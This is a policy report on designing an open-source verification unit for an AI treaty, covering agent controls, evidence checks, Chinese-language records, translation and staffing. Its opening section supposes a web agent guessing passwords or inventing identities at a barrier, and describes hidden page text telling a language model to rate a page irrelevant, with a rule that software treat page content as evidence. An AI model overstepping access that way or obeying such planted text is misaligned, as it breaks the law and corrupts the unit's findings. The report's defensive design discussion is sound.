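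### Rules for agents and checks on evidence

An AI agent that searches the web on its own can break the law faster than a person can. If told to find a permit, it might guess a password or open an account under an invented name, both of which the model charter forbids. The unit should give agents only the login details it has paid for, block them from everything behind other logins, and log every page they request. When an agent reaches a barrier, it should stop and report it to a person. A closed archive may be worth noting, since the unit has to list the records it could not obtain.

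Some of the material agents collect will be false. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warns that both honest mistakes and deliberate deception can compromise open-source analysis, including analysis of scientific papers. A state might try to deceive an AI inspectorate by publishing a mundane explanation for its own suspicious hall, or by forging a tender to make a rival look guilty. A web page can also contain text that is invisible to human readers but not to a language model, such as an instruction to rate the page as irrelevant. Software should therefore treat everything on a page as evidence and never follow instructions it finds there.

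Parada and colleagues warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate someone else. Even before AI, a Swedish agency edited aerial photographs to cover a government organisation's headquarters with trees and fields. AI may help detect such changes, but comparing independent sources is probably safer. A forger who adds a building to one company's image would also have to alter the free European and American images from the same week. Those images are too coarse to show fans, but they can show whether a large hall exists. Pabian describes using coarse archives to find the last date on which a building was not yet there. Researchers used this method with images at a resolution of 80 to 250 metres to date the start of Syria's secret reactor to about July 2001.

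A human analyst should approve each finding. Before signing, the analyst should read the original document, with a colleague's help if they don't know the language, and should look at the image before seeing the software's label for it. A second analyst should then try to prove the finding wrong. Local knowledge often settles the question. In 2013 a former CIA analyst drew attention to a "mystery complex" in China on Google Earth, and the story spread through the media until a blogger who knew the area explained that it was a new industrial park.

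Pabian also recommends that analysts label each conclusion "suspect", "possible" or "probable", in rising order of confidence, because readers will take an unlabelled statement as certain. An AI unit should label each step of a finding separately, because a single label would hide the weakest step. In the case of the county hall, the unit might be certain that a building exists, consider it probable that the building is a data centre, and consider it only possible that it will hold AI chips.

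### Keeping searches secret

The unit's searches can reveal what it suspects. A website's owner can see which pages a visitor opens, and a satellite company knows which places a customer orders images of. The company that runs an online translation service or AI model receives whatever text an analyst enters, and the agreement may cover that company. If a state learns that the unit has looked up a county's power company three times in a week, it has time to move the chips or prepare an explanation.

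The unit needs two networks. Machines on the first connect to the internet and collect broadly, downloading every tender on a procurement website instead of one, or pictures of an entire industrial district instead of a single roof. Files then pass through a virus check and a one-way link to the second network, which is air-gapped. The unit keeps the declarations and its case files there, and analysts do most of their work on it. When analysts need something more, they send a request to the collection staff without giving the reason, and the collectors mix it in with routine requests.

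This slows the unit's work. If files cross the link twice a day, at regular intervals, a new page waits six hours on average and up to twelve. A series of searches is slower, because each search depends on the result of the last. An analyst with an open browser could finish four in an afternoon, but they would take two days if each result had to wait for the next transfer. That is a large part of the five days a state would have to answer the unit's evidence. The unit could allow extra transfers for urgent cases, provided that it sometimes makes them when nothing is urgent, so that an observer can't tell from the traffic that a case is urgent.

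The closed network also limits the choice of AI models. Developers offer most of their strongest models only as online services, so the body would have to either use models that anyone can download, which tend to be weaker, or negotiate a private copy with a developer. Staff would have to install every update by hand, and the body would need its own AI chips. (A later section covers the cost.) If the model retrieves documents from a database, analysts can add new ones every day without retraining it. The developer of any model the unit chooses will probably be based in a state that the unit examines, so it would be sensible to give the same documents to models from two different countries and have an analyst look at any disagreement.

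The unit could still use the best online models for work that doesn't reveal what it is investigating, such as translating everything it collected that day. It could also use online agents to search for undeclared sites, if it gave them the same written questions about every county or every large builder of data centres. The operator of the model would see hundreds of similar searches and could not tell which one mattered to the unit. This would cost far more than a single search, but the charter already requires the unit to ask the same questions about every state.

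## How would the unit collect information in Chinese?

China is one of the two leading AI powers, and many public records of its data centres exist only in Chinese, on the websites of counties, universities and local companies. English-language news covers a small part of them, usually the part that mentions Nvidia or a famous developer. A unit that relied on translated news would depend on journalists for its leads, and would probably miss a county's order for electrical transformers. The IAEA still needs help with multilingual material, which suggests that a Chinese-language capability would take years to build.

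### What Chinese records show, and how they mislead

Government purchases in China can leave a series of notices: a plan to buy, an invitation to bid, an award and sometimes the contract. The award notice is usually the most useful because it names the seller and the price. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes one from June 2026. Since 2021 the buyer, the Shandong Computing Center, has been on the Entity List, a US blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. The center spent 148,500 yuan, about $22,000, on items listed as "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", which are Nvidia model names. The brand column contained only the reseller's brand, Yixin, so a search for "Nvidia" could have missed the purchase. The quantity was "one batch", and it was unclear whether the graphics cards were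 the standard version, which needs a US licence for export to China, or a version made for the Chinese market.

Energy and environmental approvals appear earlier than most other evidence. An energy review typically gives a project's expected annual electricity use, which an analyst can convert into average power. For example, 350 million kilowatt-hours a year is an average of 40 megawatts. But an approval shows only what a company plans. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centres that were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The companies wanted H100s and H200s, which US rules barred them from buying. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted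 China could get so many. An analyst who counted these plans as working chips would have added more computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus.

Company registers can link a place to a developer before anyone builds there. iNews24's *'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크* (2026) reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and Zhongwei, in Ningxia, on 21 July 2026, each with capital of more than 200 million yuan. Their registered business was "non-residential property leasing". iNews24, a South Korean site, connects the subsidiaries with computing infrastructure, but the same phrase could describe a company that rents out shops. Registered capital is also a poor guide to spending, because Chinese law generally gives shareholders up to five years to pay it in.

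Stock-exchange disclosures are usually more reliable than press releases, since a company risks penalties for a false disclosure. They can also correct an analyst's assumptions about where to look. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) notes that the developer Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' infrastructure. A search for Z.ai's own data centres would therefore miss many of the machines its models run on. Privately held developers publish no such accounts, so analysts can infer little from the absence of a disclosure.

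Papers and patents can identify equipment and the people who use it. If an engineer's paper describes a training run on 2,000 Huawei chips at a named computing centre, the unit learns that the centre had at least that many chips during the run, which may have taken place a year before the paper appeared. Patents are weaker evidence that equipment exists, because a company can patent a cooling system and never build it.

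Wu and colleagues collected job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies. In one advertisement, ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with Nvidia's software. In another, it preferred applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. The researchers concluded that ByteDance still used Nvidia chips and was exploring domestic ones. They could not tell from the advertisements how much computing power any company had.

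Job locations were more revealing. Among the advertisements that gave a location, 93% listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, so a DeepSeek job at a data centre in Inner Mongolia stood out. By August DeepSeek was recruiting a data-centre team in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026). The advertisements referred to sites ranging from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses. A company may recruit people to plan a gigawatt campus years before it has one, so the advertisements don't establish that DeepSeek has one.

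Local news and social media often have the first photographs of a site, but local officials like to announce large investment figures early. One report suggested the Horinger campus could grow to 50 buildings, but in August 2026 Epoch AI found only one new building under construction there. Old photographs also circulate with new captions, so an analyst should match each photograph to a satellite image before using it.

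### Tracing a purchase of restricted chips

A November 2026 Reuters investigation shows what analysts can learn from procurement records. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, began with Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles. A procurement record dated 21 October on the university's website showed that it had bought two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan. The chips were for its management school, and the seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

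Baptista then checked the purchase against US export rules. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001, and since 2019 the United States has normally refused licences for it. In January 2026 the United States began allowing some H200 sales to China case by case, but kept the restrictions on listed organisations.

Other records from the same university showed it was also renting chips. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s each. The work included fine-tuning AI models. In April another institute paid 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to simulate structures and fluid flow.

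Reuters widened the search to 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Shenzhen University, for example, bought three H100s in September, and Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, bought four A800s in April. Baptista concluded that Chinese institutions with military links were still getting restricted American computing power through little-known domestic suppliers.

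The records contained little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers stood. The universities, Nvidia and the US Commerce Department did not answer Reuters' questions, and Reuters could not find contact details for Shaanxi Bosuan. Chinese law requires the procuring agency to check that a supplier can deliver before it announces the winner, which makes an unfilled order less likely but does not prove that the chips arrived.

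A verification unit could test the records further by comparing prices. If each January contract covered one server running continuously, the university paid just under 11 yuan per chip per hour. A separate announcement for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences priced the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, at 10 yuan an hour. The similar prices suggest that the January contracts were genuine rentals of roughly the stated size.

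The unit would also follow different leads than a journalist would. Two H200s are far below the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, so the university would not have to declare them. The companies renting out servers matter more, because a company with many small customers may have hundreds of chips in one hall. The unit would take the suppliers' names from the awards and search for their leases, electricity contracts and other customers.

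### What has closed and what remains open

Foreign researchers lost many of their best Chinese sources in 2022 and 2023. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by investingLive, reported that China had restricted or cut off overseas access to databases of company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. On 1 April 2023 CNKI, the main academic database, closed its collections of theses, conference papers, yearbooks and census data to foreign universities. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China.

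The company databases Qichacha and TianYanCha also stopped serving users abroad. More than ten overseas subscribers to Wind, a financial data provider, told Bloomberg (2023) that they had lost access to its company register but could still use its other data. According to IAPP's *China's largest financial data provider restricts offshore access*, Wind's restrictions followed a request from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and new data rules that took effect in September 2022. ThePrint reported that a Wind salesperson attributed the loss of shareholding information to the law on sending data across borders.

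There is little sign that these sources have reopened. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a notice on Aiqicha, another company database, that the site did not support access from outside mainland China. Other services ask users to register with a Chinese phone number, which the phone company links to the owner's identity card. People also have to verify their identity before posting on social media, according to Freedom House. The model charter forbids false identities, so the unit could not borrow or buy an account to get around these checks.

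Government websites are the largest remaining source. In November 2025 Brussee tried to open all 13,508 of them through home internet connections in 14 places. He tried each one three times, waiting up to 15 seconds each time. From Shanghai, 91% opened normally, compared with 66% from Hong Kong, 65% from Taiwan, and between 47% and 50% from the other places.

Only about a tenth of the websites clearly blocked visitors by location. The others mostly timed out, and Brussee attributes this largely to bottlenecks in China's networks. The unit may be able to open slow websites with software that tries again at night, but retrying cannot get past a deliberate block.

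The blocks are unevenly spread. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, as have many of its departments and cities. Brussee also found blocking by departments of the government of Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its Horinger campus and DeepSeek is hiring. He found no sign of a single national plan. Beijing inspects government websites and can fail one over a leak of state secrets or a public scandal, which gives local officials a reason to block foreigners. The inspectors do not test access from abroad, so officials have no reason to allow it.

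These incentives make the model charter's clause on public records weak. It forbids a state to restrict them "in order to hinder the unit", but the unit could rarely prove that motive in cases like the one in 2022, when an official in Anhui blocked all foreigners. A better clause would require each state to let the unit's computers open any government website that its own citizens can open, whatever the reason for the block. The unit would still have to download entire websites to hide what interested it.

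The unit could reach some material without any such clause. Wu and colleagues used the companies' own recruitment pages in June 2026. Radio Free Asia linked to a copy of the Shandong award notice that an internet archive had saved that November, which means a computer outside China could open the page. Baptista's success is weaker evidence of access from abroad, since he reported from Beijing.

Officials sometimes edit pages that foreigners can open, so the unit would need its dated copies to show what a page originally said. According to Brussee, after the UN human rights office drew on Chinese government websites for its 2022 report on Xinjiang, officials took several of the sources offline and later put them back without the sensitive passages.

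### The danger to people inside China

A person in China may not be able to tell whether helping the unit is legal. Brussee explains that under Chinese law, information connected with national security can be a state secret even if nobody has marked it as one. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to prevent leaks that arise when someone combines pieces of published data. The same concern appears in regulations from 2024. The unit's work is to combine published data, so a student who sent it fifty harmless tenders might be at risk for the collection even though every tender was public.

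In 2023 China also widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that relate to national security but are not formally secret. That April, police visited the Shanghai office of the American consultancy Bain and questioned its staff, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). A freelance researcher in Hohhot would have much less protection than Bain, which could hire lawyers and attract press coverage.

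The unit should do all its Chinese-language collection from outside China and use only public material. Neither the unit nor its contractors should pay anyone in China to visit a site, copy a file or log in to a database. Commercial services that route traffic through home connections in Shanghai would let the unit reach nine in ten government websites, but the police might ask the owner of the connection to explain the requests.

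Someone in China may still write to the unit with a tip. Analysts should not reply with questions, because a reply could turn a single message into an arrangement to supply information. They should pass the message to the body's whistleblower programme staff, who would be trained to protect the sender. Analysts should also remove the names of junior officials, bloggers and job applicants from findings that do not depend on them.

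The unit will miss some evidence by following these rules. A local photographer could find out in an hour whether a hall has cooling towers, while the unit might wait a week for a clear satellite image. If the body needs a closer look, it can lawfully send inspectors with the state's knowledge.

### How good is machine translation?

Current systems translate Chinese fluently, but their remaining mistakes are often in the terms that matter most to an analyst. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems on 10,000 difficult pairs of Chinese and English texts from 12 fields. An AI model scored each translation out of 100, and the researchers separately counted how often the systems used the expected translation of a technical term.

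| Field | Average quality mark | Expected terms used |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 92 | 58% |
| Law | 92 | 59% |
| Science and technology | 88 | 66% |

The true error rate for terms is lower than the last column suggests. The count treated correct synonyms as mistakes, and the averages include small, weak models and translations from English into Chinese. Li and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, also chose unusually hard texts, and developers have released stronger models since May 2026. The 12 fields did not include government procurement. The result still shows that a high overall mark does not guarantee that the terms are right.

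The same test suggests that the unit could translate Chinese well with a model run on its closed network. Google's Gemma4-31B, which anyone can download, scored 90.6 for translation from Chinese into English, compared with 91.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 77.8 for Microsoft Translator, a conventional online service.

Older tests found worse problems with idioms, which are common in Chinese news and social media. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) checked 900 translations by nine systems, and the best, GPT-4, made mistakes in 28% of cases. Newer models are probably much better. Automatic quality scores also agreed poorly with people's judgements of the idioms. That problem may outlast the high error rates, so the unit should not let software alone grade its translations.

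Three terms show how a small mistake could change an assessment. The rack example below is an illustration.

| Term | Meaning | Likely mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4万千瓦 | Four times ten thousand kilowatts, or 40 megawatts | "4 megawatts" | The unit may drop a large site |
| 标准机架 ("standard rack") | In Chinese government statistics, 2.5 kilowatts of capacity | Treating it as a physical cabinet of AI servers | 10,000 racks are 25 megawatts, but would be 400 at 40 kilowatts per cabinet |
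| 竣工验收备案 ("completion acceptance filing") | The builder has filed the papers for a finished, inspected building | "Entered operation" | The unit counts chips that nobody has installed |

The first term would also cause errors in the unit's number-checking program. The program would flag the correct "40" as a mistake and accept the wrong "4", unless it was programmed to read 万 as ten thousand.

The third comes from a real case. In September 2026 a local government announced a completion acceptance filing for another building at Horinger and called it a critical step towards operation. Epoch AI took this to mean the structure was finished and allowed three more months for the owner to install servers. If its analysts had read the announcement as the start of operation, they would have raised their estimate for the campus from 81,000 to 104,000 H100-equivalents three months too early.

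### What still needs a fluent specialist

A specialist is most valuable before translation, when the unit decides what to search for. Local documents give computing halls vague names that vary by province, and someone who reads these documents every day will notice a new name. Software will find it only if the new documents resemble old ones.

The specialist also has to judge how much authority a document has. For many private investments, a Chinese company only has to file its plans with the government (备案) and does not need formal approval. Translating 备案 as "approved" makes a speculative project sound official. A plan to "strive" (力争) to open a data centre by 2027 is a weaker commitment than a plan to "ensure" (确保) that it opens by then. Even if an AI model translates both verbs correctly, an analyst who doesn't know the conventions could miss the difference.

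People on social media often replace sensitive words with nicknames or with characters that sound the same. A specialist can recognize these substitutions, and can also spot a forged notice that uses the wrong office's name or numbering. Specialists make mistakes too, especially late in a long day of reading tenders, so the second analyst who checks a finding should also read Chinese.

### Groups that already do this work

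The unit would have help from a small number of research groups, newsletters and consultancies. These groups now divide translation between people and AI models. Epoch AI, for example, says that Wu or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the translations for its work on job advertisements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has used Chinese job advertisements to study demand for AI workers and publishes English translations of Chinese policy documents. The newsletter ChinAI, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding started in 2018, translates Chinese articles about AI.

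ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. *China's AI compute centers*, a consultancy's analysis (Tao, 2025), reports that a Chinese industry conference gave a total of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion calculations a second) for June 2025, equivalent to only about 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's figure includes computing that Chinese companies use remotely, and the two figures may refer to different dates, but these differences may not explain the entire gap. An inspectorate would have to find out what the official total includes before comparing it with a declaration.

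These groups choose subjects that interest their mostly American and European readers, so they write far more about DeepSeek than about a county power company. They have also had to adapt to the closures. *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (The China Project, 2023) quotes researchers who said they had been able to continue their work despite losing access to databases. The unit could learn from the groups' glossaries and search methods, and might hire some of them under contract, which a later section discusses. It would still need its own staff to read local records that nobody else translates and to research any question it wants to keep secret.

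### Would Chinese-language work single China out?

China could reasonably object that a body with a team of Chinese-language specialists and no "English-language team" is treating it as the suspect. The imbalance would be partly one of appearance, because most analysts at an international body can read American county records without special training. Chinese would presumably also be one of the body's official languages if China helped to found it. The appearance would still matter, however, and the unit's published accounts could show more time spent on China even if it asked the same questions about both countries, because finding and translating a Chinese tender takes longer than reading one from Texas.

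The unit could publish two totals of its effort for each state, one for collecting and translating records and one for analysing them, and use the second to show that it divides its effort as the charter requires. It should also record obstacles in the same way for every state. Brussee notes that the United States blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of its government and military websites, so China could fairly ask whether the unit lists American restrictions as well as Chinese ones.

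The unit should employ Chinese nationals, both for their knowledge and because China would have less reason to trust a team without them. They and their American colleagues should all work on Chinese, American and other files, so that no file on either country depends on the judgement of one nationality.

The unit should send China every finding with the original Chinese text and the translation side by side. China could then use its five days to correct any mistranslated term.

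## Who should work in the unit?

The IAEA's vacancy notices are a good guide to staffing, because its analysts already do the nearest equivalent of this work. The agency hires them on the UN's professional scale, where P2 is junior and P5 is senior. The table combines notices for open-source and imagery analysts. Pay is the starting salary plus an adjustment for living costs in Vienna. The pay figures come only from the notices for open-source analysts, which have different dates.

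| Grade | Experience | Open-source analyst | Imagery analyst | Starting pay, tax-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (associate) | 2 years | Researches assigned states and drafts parts of reports | Helps to collect and analyse images | $85,000 |
| P3 | 5 years | Joins state evaluations and helps to check declarations | Analyses images and joins inspections on request | $109,000 |
| P4 | 7 years | Leads teams, trains colleagues and develops tools | Writes reports, reviews colleagues' reports and develops methods | $131,000 |
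| P5 (senior) | 10 years | Leads complex analyses and mentors the section | Leads a group of analysts and reviews their work | $139,000 |

At the IAEA, P2 and P3 posts require a bachelor's degree and P4 and P5 posts require a master's, although extra years of experience can replace it. The agency's *Associate Satellite Imagery Analyst* (2018), a job description for a junior post, accepts an equivalent qualification from a military or national imagery organisation instead of a degree.

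In its notices, the IAEA asks associate open-source analysts for two years of open-source research on technical subjects. Knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle is an advantage at that level and a requirement at P3. An AI unit could likewise hire good researchers and teach them about data centres. Andersson planned to give new imagery analysts a three-week course on the nuclear fuel cycle and inspectors' work, followed by five weeks of joint training with inspectors, spread over two years. He also thought experience of producing intelligence reports mattered more than research qualifications in remote sensing.

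The job notices require excellent English and treat Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish only as assets. An AI unit should not copy these rules, because it could then fill every post without hiring anyone able to read a tender written in Chinese.

### The roles in an AI unit

Regional and language analysts would do most of the searching, each covering a set of countries. A second Chinese reader has to check every finding based on Chinese records, so the unit needs at least three people fluent in Chinese to keep working when one is away.

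Data-centre and power engineers would estimate what a building can hold. They should have designed or run such sites, so that they notice implausible estimates and catch errors like that of Epoch AI's staff, who mistook condensers for cooling towers. Chip and trade specialists would follow hardware through resellers and across borders. Former customs or export-control officials would suit this role, and the IAEA lists such experience as an asset for its P4 open-source analysts.

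Imagery analysts would monitor known sites, look for new ones and prepare material for inspectors. They should visit some declared data centres, because someone who has stood beside a cooling unit will recognise it more easily from above. The IAEA's job notice for a *Satellite Imagery Analyst (P3)* provides for similar visits to nuclear sites. The visits should be limited, however. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes a plan to rotate staff between inspections and analysis, which turned into a "tug of war" over the few experienced people. Two weeks of visits a year per analyst would probably teach them enough without leaving the unit short of staff.

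The machine-learning specialist would choose and test the unit's AI models, and data engineers would run the collection software, the database and the two networks.

The editor challenges drafts. At the IAEA, senior analysts do part of this work. According to the notice for the IAEA's *Senior Safeguards Analyst (Satellite Imagery)(P5)* (2024), the post holder reviews analysts' products for relevance, objectivity and completeness. But the post holder also leads the analysts, and may be reviewing a conclusion he or she suggested. An AI unit should give the job to someone who takes no part in the research. For the county computing hall in the invented case, the editor would ask what else could explain the 40-megawatt supply. The head could overrule the editor, but the objection would stay in the file.

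### How many people?

Imagery is the easiest part to staff because Andersson's blueprint implies that each person in his middle-sized unit would complete about 36 tasks a year. At that rate, an AI unit that reviewed 60 sites four times a year would need 6.7 people for its 240 reviews, rounded up to seven. In his plan, one person in four would mainly buy and catalogue images, so one or two of the seven would do the same.

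Seven analysts would be barely enough. They could complete about 252 tasks a year, but the model charter reserves a fifth of their time for searches nobody has requested, which leaves about 202. The unit could still cover all 60 sites by reviewing 40 of them four times a year and the 20 least active twice.

The rate is uncertain because Andersson estimated it in 2000 for a unit that did not yet exist. With today's software, an analyst might check a familiar hall in a day, but a first estimate of a new hall's capacity could take more than a week. If automation doubled the rate to 72 tasks per person, four people could do the 240 reviews. If data centres proved harder to assess than Andersson's nuclear sites and the rate fell to 24, the unit would need ten people. The body should therefore measure the rate in a pilot before it fills all seven posts.

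There is no comparable rate for the other roles, so the remaining numbers in this illustration are judgements. The working unit has two people in most specialist roles so that they can check each other's work and cover absences.

| Role | Working unit | Seed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 1 |
| Editor | 1 | 0 |
| Regional and language analysts | 4 | 2 |
| Imagery analysts | 7 | 1 |
| Data-centre and power engineers | 2 | 1 |
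| Chip and trade specialists | 2 | 0 |
| Machine-learning specialist | 1 | 0 |
| Data engineers | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 6 |

The seed unit's biggest gap is in imagery. At Andersson's rate, one analyst could review only nine sites four times a year, and would have no time left for searches. One person is also below his minimum of three, so the seed unit would have to get most of its image analysis from outside. (The next section discusses contracts.)

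It would also have no one to trace chips through a chain of resellers. The head would have to edit the drafts, including those he or she commissioned, so the body should lend a reviewer from another department for any serious finding. Two readers of Chinese are enough to check each other's work, but the unit could not complete a finding based on Chinese records while one was on holiday. It would also have too few people to meet the charter's requirement to put the same written questions to every party. It should begin with the United States and China, and say in its annual account which states it has not yet covered.

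The seed unit and the unit of 20 also need staff at different grades. Andersson wanted mostly P4 and P5 staff, with a lower-paid support grade for the person who kept the image database. That suits a seed unit, where nobody has time to train beginners. A unit of 20 can take on several P2 and P3 analysts because it has enough senior staff to supervise them, and it will later need those analysts to replace people who leave.

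### Competing with AI companies

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The paper, based on work at an Uppsala University workshop in April 2026, points out that arms control has usually recruited from fields with few private employers, whereas AI has many.

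Tax narrows the gap slightly. For someone who would otherwise pay 35% in tax, the IAEA's starting P4 pay of $131,000 is equivalent to a taxable salary of about $200,000, and staff also receive benefits such as a rental subsidy and help with school fees. But $500,000 is still two and a half times as much, and no international body is likely to pay its analysts several times what it pays its Director-General.

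Most of the unit's posts, however, do not require knowing how to train a leading AI model. The people who are good at reading land registers, counting cooling units or tracing resellers now work for newspapers, research groups, customs services and satellite companies, where pay is much closer to the UN's. Data-centre engineers may be harder to attract while companies are building so many sites, and the unit might have to look for people late in their careers who want a change. The machine-learning specialist needs to test and run existing models, which is a more common skill than developing new ones.

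Experience training frontier models would help with a few questions. For example, an engineer with that experience could judge whether a published method lets 20 small sites work as one large site, or how much compute a model described in a paper probably needed. The unit might face such questions several times a year, which isn't often enough to justify a full-time post. Other parts of the inspectorate, such as any team that checks what declared chips are computing, would need these skills much more.

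UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection body in Iraq, had a similar shortage. It found that very few people, from very few states, had experience of producing chemical and biological agents in bulk and putting them into weapons. It kept a small permanent core and trained a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries, whom it could hire at short notice on short UN contracts. An AI unit could keep a roster of perhaps ten former AI laboratory engineers and hire each for a week or two when needed. They should have to sell any shares in AI companies first, because a finding about a secret data centre could move those companies' share prices.

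The roster does not solve every shortage. UNMOVIC never had enough interpreters and translators who were technically competent and knew the local jargon. An AI unit would probably have the same trouble finding people who understand both Chinese procurement documents and electrical engineering. Pairing a language analyst with an engineer may work better than waiting for one person with both skills.

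### Fixed terms and lost experience

Term limits may force out analysts who accept the pay. The IAEA normally limits professional staff to seven years. Its vacancy notice *Safeguards Information Analyst (Satellite Imagery)(P4)* (2025) offers an initial three-year contract, including a year's probation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the OPCW's seven-year limit causes a brain drain, and they advise an AI body to learn from it.

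In a unit of 20 where everyone stays for seven years, about three people leave each year. If a newcomer takes a year to become fully useful, about three of the 20 are still learning at any time. If everyone left at the end of a three-year contract, the unit would lose about seven people a year, a third of its staff. UNSCOM had a severe form of this problem, because it often could not get the same inspectors back for a second visit, and new ones spent much of their time catching up.

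Term limits do open posts to more countries, prevent a few long-serving officials from dominating the work, and bring in people with recent technical knowledge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that capabilities in the field change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so recent knowledge matters. But the benefits vary by role. A machine-learning specialist's knowledge may be out of date after five years, whereas a language analyst who has read one province's tenders for ten years is better at it than ever. The body could keep a seven-year limit for the technical posts and let language analysts and the editor stay for twelve or more.

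Short contracts can also make analysts cautious. UNMOVIC saw its chairman's power not to renew the contracts of unsuitable staff as an advantage. In an open-source unit, the same power could discourage an analyst from writing an awkward finding about the United States or China in the year before a renewal. A small staff panel, rather than the Director-General alone, should decide renewals and give its reasons in writing.

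### Where staff come from

UNSCOM chose its inspectors mainly for expertise, while UNMOVIC gave more weight to geographical spread. UNMOVIC concluded that this had helped, since Iraq could not accuse every team of pursuing a hidden agenda and staff with different viewpoints could temper one another's judgements. A unit of 20 could cap each nationality at four people, which would leave at least 12 posts for people from outside the United States and China. The cap need not weaken the unit's Chinese-language work, because countries such as Singapore and Malaysia have many people who read both Chinese and English.

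Chinese staff would need special protection, because the unit's work could break China's secrecy laws. The agreement should give all staff immunity for their official work, but immunity would not protect their relatives at home from pressure. The unit should therefore not name individual analysts in its findings.

### Experts paid by governments

A new unit could fill gaps quickly by borrowing people. The IAEA takes cost-free experts for one to seven years when it cannot easily find or afford their skills, and a government pays some or all of the cost. It also takes junior professional officers, who are early in their careers, usually stay for two years and cost the agency nothing. In 2022, governments' voluntary contributions paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior officers in IAEA safeguards, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

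These people do more than support work. The associate imagery post described earlier was of this kind, as was the post in the IAEA's *Associate Safeguards Information Analyst (Open Source)* (2019), and both job descriptions include contributing to state evaluations. The IAEA is stricter about inspectors, whose salaries come only from the regular budget. Officials told GAO that the agency can't rely on voluntary money for core functions because it is not guaranteed. The same reasoning applies to the analysts an AI verification body could not do without.

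Free staff may also get worse over time. UNMOVIC recalls that many governments lent UNSCOM their best experts in the early years but later tended to offer less experienced people. The offers would also probably come mostly from one side. In 2022 the United States had 105 support tasks for IAEA safeguards and China had three, though this is only a rough guide because many of these tasks involve equipment or research rather than staff. An AI unit that accepted every offer could soon have several Americans paid by the US government examining Chinese data centres.

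The loyalty of experts on loan from a ministry is open to doubt even if none of them is a spy, because they expect to return to the ministry and know that a finding that embarrasses it could harm their careers. Some UN inspectors probably were spies, according to Åke Sellström, a Swede who worked for UNSCOM. The NZ Herald reports that he recalled one colleague making too many copies of documents and others visiting their embassies at night, which they were not really allowed to do.

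Putting everyone on the body's own payroll would reduce the problem but not remove it. SUNS (1999), a development news bulletin, describes the case of Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official at the UN who defected. One of his aides was believed to be a KGB officer whose job was to watch him. Both men were on the UN Secretariat's payroll and well paid. The unit therefore needs safeguards for all its staff, with stricter ones for those a government pays.

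The first safeguard is an oath to take no instructions from any government or company. IAEA staff already work under such a rule. The oath gives an honest analyst a clear reason to refuse instructions from an embassy and gives the body grounds to dismiss anyone who accepts them, though it will not stop a spy.

Restricted access is more useful. Analysts should see only the declarations and case files they need, and the system should record every document they open, copy or print. The log would then show someone like Sellström's colleague with the copies. Technical posts need particular care, because a data engineer who maintains a database may be able to read everything in it. The IAEA has created a senior data engineer post for a cost-free expert. An AI body should have only its own employees run the closed network and let government-paid engineers build and test software on the open one.

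Cooling-off periods keep people away from work where they have a conflict of interest. For example, someone who joins from an AI company could stay off files about that company for two years, and on leaving could be barred for a year from advising any company or government on its compliance. A longer or broader ban would put off recruits, who may have few other potential employers. The rule about leaving hardly works for cost-free experts, because they usually return to jobs with the government that lent them. The body therefore has to control what these experts see and decide while they are in the unit.

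The unit could limit government-paid experts to four of its 20 staff, with no more than one from any state, and choose each of them from several candidates. No government-paid expert should be the head or the editor. An expert paid by the United States or China should not write or check findings about either country, but could train colleagues, improve the cooling model or work on other states.

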